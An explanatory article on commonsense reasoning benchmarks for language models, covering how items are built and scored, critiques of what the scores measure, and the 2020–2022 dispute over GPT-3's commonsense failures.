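# Commonsense reasoning benchmarks for language models and whether they measure common sense

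## What commonsense benchmarks are and how they are scored

Commonsense reasoning benchmarks are sets of questions about everyday life that researchers use to compare language models. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to estimate how probable each possible next word is; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Most of the questions are multiple choice. A typical one describes a woman who has spilled a meal on the floor and asks which of three things she may want to do next; the right answer is to mop up. Because most adults find such questions trivial, many researchers have treated a model's score as a sign of whether it can reason about ordinary life, but this interpretation is disputed.

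A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Each question, together with its answer options, is an item. The wrong options are distractors, and the answer key records which option the benchmark's makers count as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the model's choice matches the key. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the chance score, which is what random guessing gets on average. The chance score is 50% on items with two options and 25% on items with four.

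### What AI researchers mean by common sense

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and derive further sentences from them. He noted that programs could already do some things that require high intelligence in people, but nobody had yet reproduced verbal reasoning so simple that practically anyone can do it. He said a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. He did not specify how wide that class must be, and the field has never really settled the question.

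For decades after 1959, researchers worked largely on writing commonsense knowledge down. *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, by Davis and Marcus, mentions Pat Hayes's essays on everyday physics and Doug Lenat's attempt to build a large machine-readable store of ordinary facts. Their earlier survey, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is the usual reference for what the term covers. It describes basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people, and the ability to draw conclusions from it. Its sample questions include whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People answer such questions easily but rarely write the answers down, because their readers already know them. Researchers call this gap between what is true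 and what people say reporting bias. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. Reporting bias is one reason to expect trouble for a system that learns from text alone.

The 2015 survey also contains a small experiment that anticipates much of the later argument. Google Translate correctly rendered "The electrician is working" into German with a verb for labouring, and "The telephone is working" with a verb for functioning. When Davis and Marcus put a few more words between the noun and the verb ("The telephone on the desk is working"), it used the verb for functioning for the electrician and the verb for labouring for the telephone. They attributed the errors to the program's reliance on which German words often appear close together. On the short sentences, this statistical substitute for knowledge about electricians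 and telephones gave the same output as the knowledge would have.

Nobody can observe common sense directly, only performance on tasks that seem to need it. Psychologists call an ability like this a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about the construct. A vocabulary test in very small print has poor construct validity because some people will fail it for lack of glasses. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) argue that scores on HellaSwag, one of the most popular commonsense benchmarks, do not support the conclusion that the highest-scoring model has the best commonsense reasoning.

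### Five widely used test sets

Davis and Marcus called for more benchmarks in 2015, and many followed. Five that researchers still use appeared in 2018 and 2019. They differ most in where their items come from, though all of them depended on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) built its questions from ConceptNet, a database that links concepts by relations such as "causes" or "is located at". A worker received one concept, such as *river*, and three others with the same relation to it, such as *waterfall*, *bridge* and *valley*. The worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. The other two served as distractors, and each question got two more. The distractors were meant to be hard to eliminate on surface clues because they were close in meaning to the answer. The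 location relation produced 47% of the questions, so the test leans heavily towards knowing where things are.

To build PIQA, Bisk and colleagues showed workers pages from instructables.com, a site with instructions for making and repairing things, and asked them to write a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. They used the pages because workers without them kept writing about forks, knives, hammers and drills. In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

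*SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) starts from ATOMIC, a database of some 24,000 short events with typical causes and effects. Workers turned an event into a small story, then wrote a question and answers. Some of the distractors (wrong answers) sound right because they correctly answer a different question about the same story. For instance, when the question is about what comes after the event, a distractor may describe what a person needed to do before it.

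The WinoGrande items are based on Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two reverses what a pronoun refers to. For *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had workers write such pairs about two people or two objects, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Each pair had to contain a word from a randomly assigned article on WikiHow, an online how-to manual, which made the topics much more varied in pilot runs. For *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) also used WikiHow, along with video captions. The right ending for each item is the text that came next in the source, and a language model wrote the wrong endings.

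| Benchmark | Task | Options (chance score) | Source of items | Human score | Short item, keyed answer in bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (about 44,000 items) | Fill a blank with one of two names or things | 2 (50%) | Sentence pairs by crowdworkers | 94.0% | Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. **Robert** / Samuel |
| HellaSwag (about 70,000) | Choose what comes next | 4 (25%) | Video captions and WikiHow; machine-written distractors | 95.6% | A man is sitting on a roof. He… **starts pulling up roofing on a roof** / is holding a Rubik's cube / two others |
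| PIQA (about 21,000) | Choose the way to reach a practical goal | 2 (50%) | Crowdworkers, with instructables.com as a prompt | 94.9% | To find something lost on the carpet, cover the end of the vacuum with: a solid seal / **a hair net** |
| Social IQA (37,588) | Answer a question about people in a short story | 3 (33.3%) | Crowdworkers, from ATOMIC events | 84.4% | Alex spills the food she has cooked. What will she want to do? run around in the mess / **mop up** / taste the food |
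| CommonsenseQA (12,247) | Answer a one-line question | 5 (20%) | Crowdworkers, from ConceptNet | 88.9% | Where on a river can a person hold up a cup and catch water on a sunny day? bridge / mountain / pebble / valley / **waterfall** |

The human scores for HellaSwag and PIQA come from a majority vote among several workers, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so one person working alone would probably score a little lower. The PIQA workers had also passed a qualifying test. The human score for Social IQA is based on a sample of 900 test items.

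### From probabilities to a score

Benchmark scores from 2019 and today often come from different procedures. In 2019, researchers usually fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on thousands of the benchmark's own items and then tested it on items they had held back. On WinoGrande, the best score rose from 59.4% with 800 training items to 79.1% with about 41,000. Evaluators now mostly test models without fine-tuning them on the benchmark. Chizhov and colleagues got 58.9% on WinoGrande this way from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model far larger than those of 2019. The difference in procedure probably explains most of the gap between that score and 79.1%.

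Without fine-tuning there are two common ways to get an answer out of a model. Log-likelihood scoring uses the thing a language model computes anyway, the probability of text. The evaluator gives the model the question, appends one option, and reads off the probability of each word of the option given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option. In practice evaluators add up logarithms, which ranks the options identically and avoids vanishingly small numbers. For a question $x$ and an option made up of the words $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, the score is

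$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1}).$$

The evaluator repeats this for every option and takes the one with the highest score as the model's answer. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example below treats each word as one token.)

Take the HellaSwag item about the man on the roof, with invented probabilities. For "is holding a Rubik's cube" suppose the five words get 0.4, 0.05, 0.5, 0.001 and 0.9. "Rubik's" is very unlikely on a roof, but once it is there, "cube" is nearly certain. The product is 0.000009 and its natural logarithm is −11.6. For "starts pulling up roofing on a roof" suppose the seven words get 0.02, 0.05, 0.2, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Nothing in that ending is as odd as a Rubik's cube, yet the product is only 0.0000005, with a logarithm of −14.5. Similar invented figures for the other two endings complete the item:

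| Ending | Words | Total log-likelihood | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| is holding a Rubik's cube | 5 | **−11.6** | −2.32 |
| starts pulling up roofing on a roof | 7 | −14.5 | **−2.07** |
| is ripping level tiles off | 5 | −19.8 | −3.97 |
| is using wrap to wrap a pair of skis | 9 | −26.1 | −2.90 |

The model's answer is the Rubik's cube when the options are scored by total log-likelihood, so the item counts as wrong. Dividing each total by the number of words changes the answer to the roofing, which is the option marked correct, even though the model's probabilities are the same. The unadjusted total favours short options because each additional word has a probability below one and so lowers the total. Dividing by the number of characters, another common adjustment, also selects the roofing (−0.41 against −0.46 for the cube).

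It is less clear whether such adjustments remove the effect of length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate* (2026) treats dividing by character length as a cure for the bias. But Chizhov and colleagues still found a correlation with length on HellaSwag after averaging per token, and also after dividing by length in bytes, which for plain English text is nearly the same as characters. With the average per token, the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% on items where the right ending was the longest and 59% on the rest. They attribute this partly to words becoming easier to predict as a passage goes on, so that averaging favours long options. HellaSwag itself may also contribute, because its machine-written endings are often shorter than the real ones. Another correction, pointwise mutual information, accounts for some phrases being likely whatever the question is, by comparing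 an option's probability after the question with its probability without it.

The other method works like a multiple-choice exam. The evaluator shows the model the question with all its options, labelled by letter or number, and asks for the label of the best one. The model may write its answer out, or the evaluator may compare the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D, so option length has no direct effect on the calculation. The model can also compare the roofing ending with the tiles ending, which it cannot do when log-likelihood scoring presents each ending separately. But a small model may fail to match its choice to a letter even when it gives the right ending the highest probability. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, provides for both methods because smaller base models (models trained only to continue text) need the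 format with separate options, while larger ones can handle the lettered list.

The choice of scoring method can change which model ranks higher. Chizhov and colleagues used both methods to test two models on HellaSwag, each with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). OLMo 2 beat Qwen 2.5 by 87% to 84% when scored by average log-likelihood, but Qwen 2.5 led by 92% to 86% when the models had to write the number of the right ending. The items and the answer key were the same in both tests. Anyone who uses HellaSwag scores to rank models by common sense therefore has to specify the scoring method. Gu and colleagues complain more generally that researchers evaluate different models on the same task in different ways, so others cannot reproduce claims about which model is best.

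### How researchers use the tests now

When HellaSwag appeared in 2019, the best model scored 47.3%, less than half the human score. Qwen 2.5, released in 2024, scores 92% in the 2026 version of the study by Chizhov and colleagues, within four points of the human score. The strongest current models are much more capable in general than Qwen 2.5, so they have only a few points left to gain on HellaSwag. Differences that small are weak evidence of which model reasons better about everyday life.

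Smaller models still have plenty of room to improve on these tests. In the same study, HellaSwag scores for eight models with one to two billion parameters ranged from 41% for a model by the French company PleIAs to 69% for SmolLM2. Gemma 3 12B, with the procedure that gave 58.9% on WinoGrande, got 79% on HellaSwag and 86% on PIQA. The tests are still used for such models. Chizhov and colleagues list Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two families of openly available models from 2025, among those whose technical reports still include HellaSwag. The first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, also used it.

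Developers also use these scores while building a model, to choose between sources of training text or design options. Log-likelihood scoring suits this purpose because it works on models that cannot yet follow instructions. Chizhov and colleagues consider HellaSwag a weak proxy for commonsense reasoning but accept that it may still give a useful engineering signal. A developer comparing two mixtures of training text can often tell which yields the better model without knowing exactly what the test measures.

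## Why fixed test sets suit applied tasks and are disputed for general reasoning

Interpreting a benchmark score as a measure of common sense requires an argument that connects the test items to the ability. The connection is fairly simple for applied tasks such as spam filtering, and much of the dispute over commonsense benchmarks is about whether they have a comparable one.

### Testing a spam filter

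Suppose an email provider draws 1,000 messages at random from last month's mail and has people label each one as spam or not. Its spam filter is right about 950 of them. The provider wants to know how often the filter is right about all the mail it handles, and the score helps estimate this because the messages were drawn at random from that mail.

Another random draw would have contained slightly easier or harder messages, so the 95% is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical distance between a score on a random sample and the score on everything the sample came from. For a proportion $\bar{s}$ of right answers on $n$ independent items, it is

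$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.0069.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 1.4 percentage points. The filter's accuracy on all of last month's mail is therefore probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 4,000 messages the margin would be half as wide.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify this step from sample to population. The test messages must be independent of the filter, so its makers must not have trained it on them. The messages must also be independent draws from one unchanging source, and there must be enough of them. These conditions never hold perfectly. Spammers change their wording, so next month's mail will differ a little from last month's. If 300 of the messages came from a single mass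 mailing, they provide much less information than 300 independent messages, and the formula gives too small a margin of error. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The provider can deal with both problems by drawing a new sample every month and treating each mailing as a group when calculating the margin.

Accuracy also doesn't fully measure what the user wants, because losing a job offer to the spam folder is worse than seeing an advertisement. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) discusses a similar case, detecting a rare disease. Accuracy is misleading there because an algorithm that never reported the disease would be right about nearly everyone. Since evaluators know what the algorithm is for, they can choose better measures that count missed cases and false alarms separately.

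AI benchmarks grew out of applied tasks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored. Competing teams got the same training data and submitted their programs to a referee for scoring. The tasks were practical, mostly speech recognition and machine translation, so a test mainly had to reflect the job the program would do.

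### The argument against carrying this over to common sense

The same formula applies when the 1,000 items are commonsense questions, so a model that answers 950 correctly also has a margin of error of 1.4 points. Critics argue in three steps that this margin does not apply to the model's common sense.

The dispute over general reasoning begins with what a test set should sample. The email provider has a record of all its mail, but nobody has a list of commonsense problems or an agreed procedure for producing one. McCarthy left open how wide a class of consequences a program with common sense must deduce, and the survey by Davis and Marcus covers topics from physical objects to other people's plans. Raji and colleagues add that knowledge of a language is relatively self-contained, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that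 claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. They conclude that making a benchmark of general commonsense bigger does not solve the problem.

An email provider can look up the right mix of messages for a spam test in its records, but common sense has no population of problems that would show how much of a test each kind should take up. The choice of mix can change the score a great deal. In CommonsenseQA, 47% of the questions are about where things are. A model that got 90% of those questions and 60% of the others right would score about 74% (0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 60). If location questions made up only a tenth of the test, the same model would score 63%. On 1,000 items, the margin of error around the 74% would be 2.7 points, far less than this 11-point difference.

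The items are therefore whatever the makers thought of or could collect. Raji and colleagues describe benchmarks of general ability as samples of convenience. One of their main examples is GLUE, a collection of tests that researchers treated as a measure of general language understanding. Its makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and cut these to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licences, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The commonsense benchmarks similarly drew on ConceptNet, WikiHow and instructables.com, which were convenient sources, but nobody chose them for containing everyday problems in the right proportions.

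Makers also leave out items that would be hard to score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how they typically look for questions that are clearly answerable and have a verifiable answer. A lot of everyday judgement fails that requirement, such as working out whether a friend who has not replied is annoyed or just busy. (Failures that critics pick by hand are not a random sample of everyday problems either.)

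From these two steps critics conclude that the margin of error applies to the dataset, not the ability. Miller's paper suggests getting around this by assuming that the items were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions, so that the score can be treated as an estimate of the underlying skill. This assumption makes the mathematics work but leaves open what the unseen questions are like. They are most naturally read as the questions the same procedure would have produced if it had continued. For PIQA, these would be more household goals and tricks from similar crowdworkers who had looked at the same website.

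The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader set of similar questions. Log-likelihood scoring normally gives the same answers every time, so benchmark accuracy measured this way has practically no random error. The 1.4 points can therefore only apply to generalized accuracy. Whether generalized accuracy amounts to common sense depends on how similar the other questions have to be to those in the test.

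Even questions from the same procedure can give quite different scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues tried to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, by following the original collection method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, which Recht and colleagues attributed to subtle differences in how the two sets were collected. The original set was large enough to make random error small, so the usual margin of error would not have suggested a drop that large.

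### How often benchmark papers define and sample what they measure

Raji and colleagues based their case mainly on two benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model" reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out those that were clearly unsuitable, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

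| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Samples items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Samples items only at random | 7.0% |
| Takes items only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| Takes items partly from such datasets | 27.0% |
| Compares results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure | 53.4% |

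The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Random sampling was rare, perhaps partly because it is often impossible, since benchmark makers must first define the space of tasks to sample from. In 55.2% of the papers, makers used at least some targeted sampling, deliberately choosing items from across a range of tasks they had defined. This can give good coverage, but it does not justify a margin of error for the whole range.

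Convenience sampling can distort a benchmark score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed moderately, with agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also provides little evidence about the five commonsense benchmarks. Only 14 of the 2,189 papers were from 2018 and 2019, when all five appeared, so the counts mostly describe later practice.

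The reviewers judged GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They wanted a clearer argument for interpreting the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning. The narrower claim about school mathematics probably holds up because the subject has much clearer boundaries than common sense.

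### Human tests are not random samples either

The sampling argument seems to rule out tests of human ability too. An intelligence test is not a random sample of all the problems that require intelligence, and a vocabulary test leaves out most of the dictionary. Employers and universities still use ability tests because the scores predict how people will do elsewhere. Commonsense benchmarks may also be useful without random sampling.

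Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, reply that human tests depend on evidence from humans. The makers of a personality test, for example, start with a theory of which traits people have and write items for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. They give the items to a sample from that group and check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts. In a simple version, the answer to item $i$ is

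$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the person's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects it, $\alpha_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The makers estimate these numbers from people's answers, revise the items that do not work, and only then use the scores to predict behaviour.

A test carries over to a new group if it has what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that language models do better when the right answer is a common string of words. If people do not share this tendency to the same degree, a person and a model with equal common sense could get different scores on the same items. There is some evidence that models and people find different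 questions hard. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST notes that the labels may also be inaccurate for humans.

Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, points out that examiners usually assume a human candidate has not memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers a question correctly could also answer a very similar one. She gave ChatGPT a new question about the same concept as an exam question on which it had earned an A+, and its answer was incoherent. This was a single question put to a 2023 model, but evaluators still have to test whether a newer model can handle such variants, which they would normally take for granted with a human candidate.

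The reply from human testing weakens the argument against benchmarks. If validation can substitute for random sampling in human tests, it could in principle do so for commonsense benchmarks, so the lack of a population to sample from does not rule them out. To validate a benchmark, researchers would test whether its scores predict how models perform on other tasks that need common sense. A full validation is harder to specify, because nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models is. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on a few pretrained ones, so a sample of all 4,500 would include many closely related models.

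### Comparing models without measuring an ability

A more practical objection is that without shared tests nobody could compare systems or check developers' claims about them. The early history of AI supports this. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Such expectations were repeatedly disappointed, and DARPA's staff had no good way to tell whether the field was making progress until they had shared training data and a common score on unseen test data.

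A fixed test set is also a statistically efficient way to compare models. Suppose one model scores 92% and another 90% on the same 1,000 items. If an analyst treats the scores as coming from separate tests, the 2-point lead has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and could easily be chance. But models tend to find the same items hard, so Miller recommends comparing their results item by item. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.8 points, and the lead is statistically significant.

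Critics of commonsense benchmarks can accept all this, because scores can be used to compare models even if they don't measure an ability. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and Sühr and colleagues say leaderboards are still useful for comparing models. The rebuilt ImageNet test set supports this view, because accuracy fell but the models' ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka also review research in which 16 models kept almost exactly the same order on other image-recognition tasks.

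Rankings of language models may not be this stable. Sühr and colleagues say rankings hold across tasks only when the models have been trained on the same data, and different companies train their language models on different data. On HellaSwag, changing only the scoring method reversed the order of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5. A benchmark can still establish which model does better on a particular set of items under a stated procedure, but people who consult a leaderboard usually want to know which model will do better on other tasks.

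### The demand for a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson think much of the confusion arises because evaluators treat scores as direct measurements. In their view, a score is always an inference that depends on a theory of what being capable means. Even reporting plain accuracy assumes a theory, namely that ability is average performance and every item is equally informative. They want evaluators to state and defend their theory.

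One alternative comes from item response theory, which many standardised tests for humans use. In a simple version, the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model that gets 73% on items of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 1. One that gets 73% on items of difficulty 1 has an ability of about 2, because its items were harder. Other theories divide ability into separate skills and specify which skills each item requires. For instance, the Social IQA item about the spilled food might require knowing that people mop floors and inferring what Alex wants.

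Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of measurement theory matters by giving seven open models questions from eight short language and reasoning tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysing the results under four theories. Plain accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way. The two theories that score skills separately also gave mostly similar results, except on social reasoning. In one, poor results on a film-recommendation task counted only against a model's social reasoning score. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, and many of the same errors counted against that instead, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

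A central problem for commonsense benchmarks is that a wrong answer may come from a missing fact or from bad reasoning. Jo and Wilson do not say which estimate of social reasoning is right, and their experiment cannot show it without separate evidence, such as a test of whether the models know the films. When a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores.

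Jo and Wilson also consider the view that benchmarks are engineering tools and need no theory, as long as the scores correlate with later performance or with developers' intuitions. They accept this use as legitimate but argue that it still rests on assumptions about which differences are meaningful and which are noise, and that these assumptions cause trouble when people reuse the results for other purposes. A developer can use HellaSwag to compare two mixtures of training text without much theory of common sense, but citing the same scores to show that a model understands everyday life requires one.

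Evaluators can also state which problems they want a score to represent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a test of 19,535 items meant to reflect the mental demands most common in real work tasks, along with some rarer ones. Its makers chose how many items to take from each of many existing benchmarks to approximate that target, and they capped each benchmark's share at 10% of the total. The items were still limited to what earlier makers had written, but the proportions follow from a stated purpose, so anyone who thinks the mix is wrong can compare it with the work people actually do.

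## Hand-picked failures as evidence, and the dispute over GPT-3

Some critics of language models write problems they expect a model to get wrong, try them out and publish the failures, without using a test set. Davis and Marcus did this in 2015 with the electrician and the telephone, and Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists more than a dozen such exercises from 2016 to July 2025, on subjects from machine translation to rhyme. The sampling problem matters less here, because one clear error refutes the claim that a model always gets such things right. But a list of failures cannot show how often the model fails, and it is much harder to say what the failures reveal about the model's abilities. People argued about this at length over GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020.

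### The August 2020 tests

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, so the test items were unfinished stories. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3's continuation began, "You are now dead." In another, a defence lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers on the morning of a court date, but he owns a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court and a bailiff shows him in.

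Marcus and Davis presented these two failures and four others in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They concluded that nobody could trust what GPT-3 wrote, and that it "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". Much of the later dispute comes from treating the same six examples as evidence for both the claim about reliability and the claim about what the model had learned.

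The full results are in a supplement by Marcus and Davis (2020), *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. The tests consisted of 157 runs of about 80 prompts. Marcus and Davis graded the continuations themselves and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which were nearly right or barely possible.

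They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered reasonably, and kept no record of how many they dropped. The list also contained near-duplicates and a few typos. They published the list for the sake of openness and firmly discouraged anyone from using it as a benchmark.

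The individual grades are more useful than the totals. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero the model always chooses the most probable word, while at 0.7, the setting he preferred, it sometimes chooses a less probable one. Sorted by temperature, the published grades show 48 successes in 82 runs (59%) at zero, but only 23 in 75 (31%) at 0.7.

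GPT-3 succeeded on two of the six failed prompts in the magazine article when it was run at the other temperature setting. In one prompt, a dining table is wider than the doorway. At temperature zero, GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw, but at 0.7 it had him take the table apart. In the other, a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 continued the story sensibly at zero, but at 0.7 it switched to the founding of a cremation association. These two examples are good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but weak evidence that it had learned nothing about tables or cigarettes.

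Marcus and Davis expected a related objection, that rewording a problem often produces the right answer. They had seen this in their own grape juice example, where GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe when they asked whether it was dangerous and offered two options. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument against relying on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

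### The exchange of June 2022

Nearly two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander described in *My Bet* what he saw as a cycle. A company releases a model, somebody (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these require true intelligence, and a bigger model then does the tasks easily. The critics find slightly harder tasks and the cycle starts again.

As evidence, Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 the six prompts from the magazine article. It got four right, and he awarded half a point for the one about the lawyer, because its answer treated a bathing suit as not normal court dress but suggested that the court might be lenient. He also tried it on nine prompts that Marcus had used in January 2020 with GPT-2, the previous model, and counted between five and seven answers as right. To check that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples to the model by hand,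 he tested it on a similar problem alongside each one.

Alexander also thought some of the supposed errors were reasonable. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted English, but a native speaker in New Jersey rarely mentions being fluent in English. When Alexander asked more directly for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English.

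Alexander predicted that larger models would keep fixing errors of this kind within a year or two. He acknowledged that this would not prove they had humanlike intelligence, because a new version of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could stop greeting people mid-conversation and still have nothing like it. But he claimed that if the GPT models did lack some essential quality, none of Marcus's examples had identified it.

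Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. He said the important question was whether the general kinds of failure persisted, and he listed failures in physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of people and objects among those that did. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of such failures within a day.

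Alexander declined, because he agreed that they would. The bet was not a good test of their disagreement anyway. If two people can try 500 hard prompts in a day, they will find 100 failures in a model that goes wrong on one in five, and ten in a model that goes wrong on one in fifty. Either number might count as "lots", so the bet could not have distinguished the two models without counting attempts as well as failures. The 2020 tests also lack a count of attempts, since Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well.

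### What happens when past failures decide the questions

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had tested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 easier questions right and a 30% chance for each of 50 harder ones. On average it gets 60 of the 100 right (45 easier and 15 harder) and 40 wrong (5 easier and 35 harder).

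Now give the same model those 40 failures again. It will get about 15 of them right:

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 35 = 4.5 + 10.5 = 15.$$

Retesting only the failures will raise the score on them from 0% to 37.5%, although the model has not changed. Rerunning all 100 questions would produce about 15 new successes and 15 new failures, leaving the total around 60.

The same arithmetic lowers a model's score when a critic screens the questions. If the critic throws out the 60 questions that the model got right on the first run and reports the second run on the other 40, the published score is also 37.5%. The model would have scored 60% on all 100 questions the critic wrote. So Alexander's choice of prompts favoured the newer model, and the screening on AI Dungeon had made GPT-3 look worse than it would have on the full set of prompts.

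Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, avoided Alexander's problem by rerunning nearly the whole list. They gave 80 prompts to the newer version of GPT-3 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50%, up from 45% in 2020, which they called only a slight improvement. The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it got some prompts wrong that the older one had got right. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that there were seven frogs on it, but in 2022 it answered five.

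But the 45% combines the two temperature settings from 2020, and the rerun used only 0.7. The fairer comparison is with the 2020 runs at 0.7, where the success rate was 31%. Matching the two lists prompt by prompt gives 74 that have a grade at that temperature from both years, a few with slightly different wording:

| Grade in 2020 | Success in 2022 | Flawed or failure in 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
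| Success | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Flawed or failure | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| Total | 37 | 37 | 74 |

If the model had not changed, gains and losses should have been about equal. There were 19 gains and 5 losses, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the prompts were independent. (They are not quite independent, since several are variants of one story about a bowl of soup.) The improvement was therefore probably much larger than the published totals suggest. If Davis and Marcus had retested only the 51 earlier flaws and failures, they would have found the 19 gains and missed all 5 losses.

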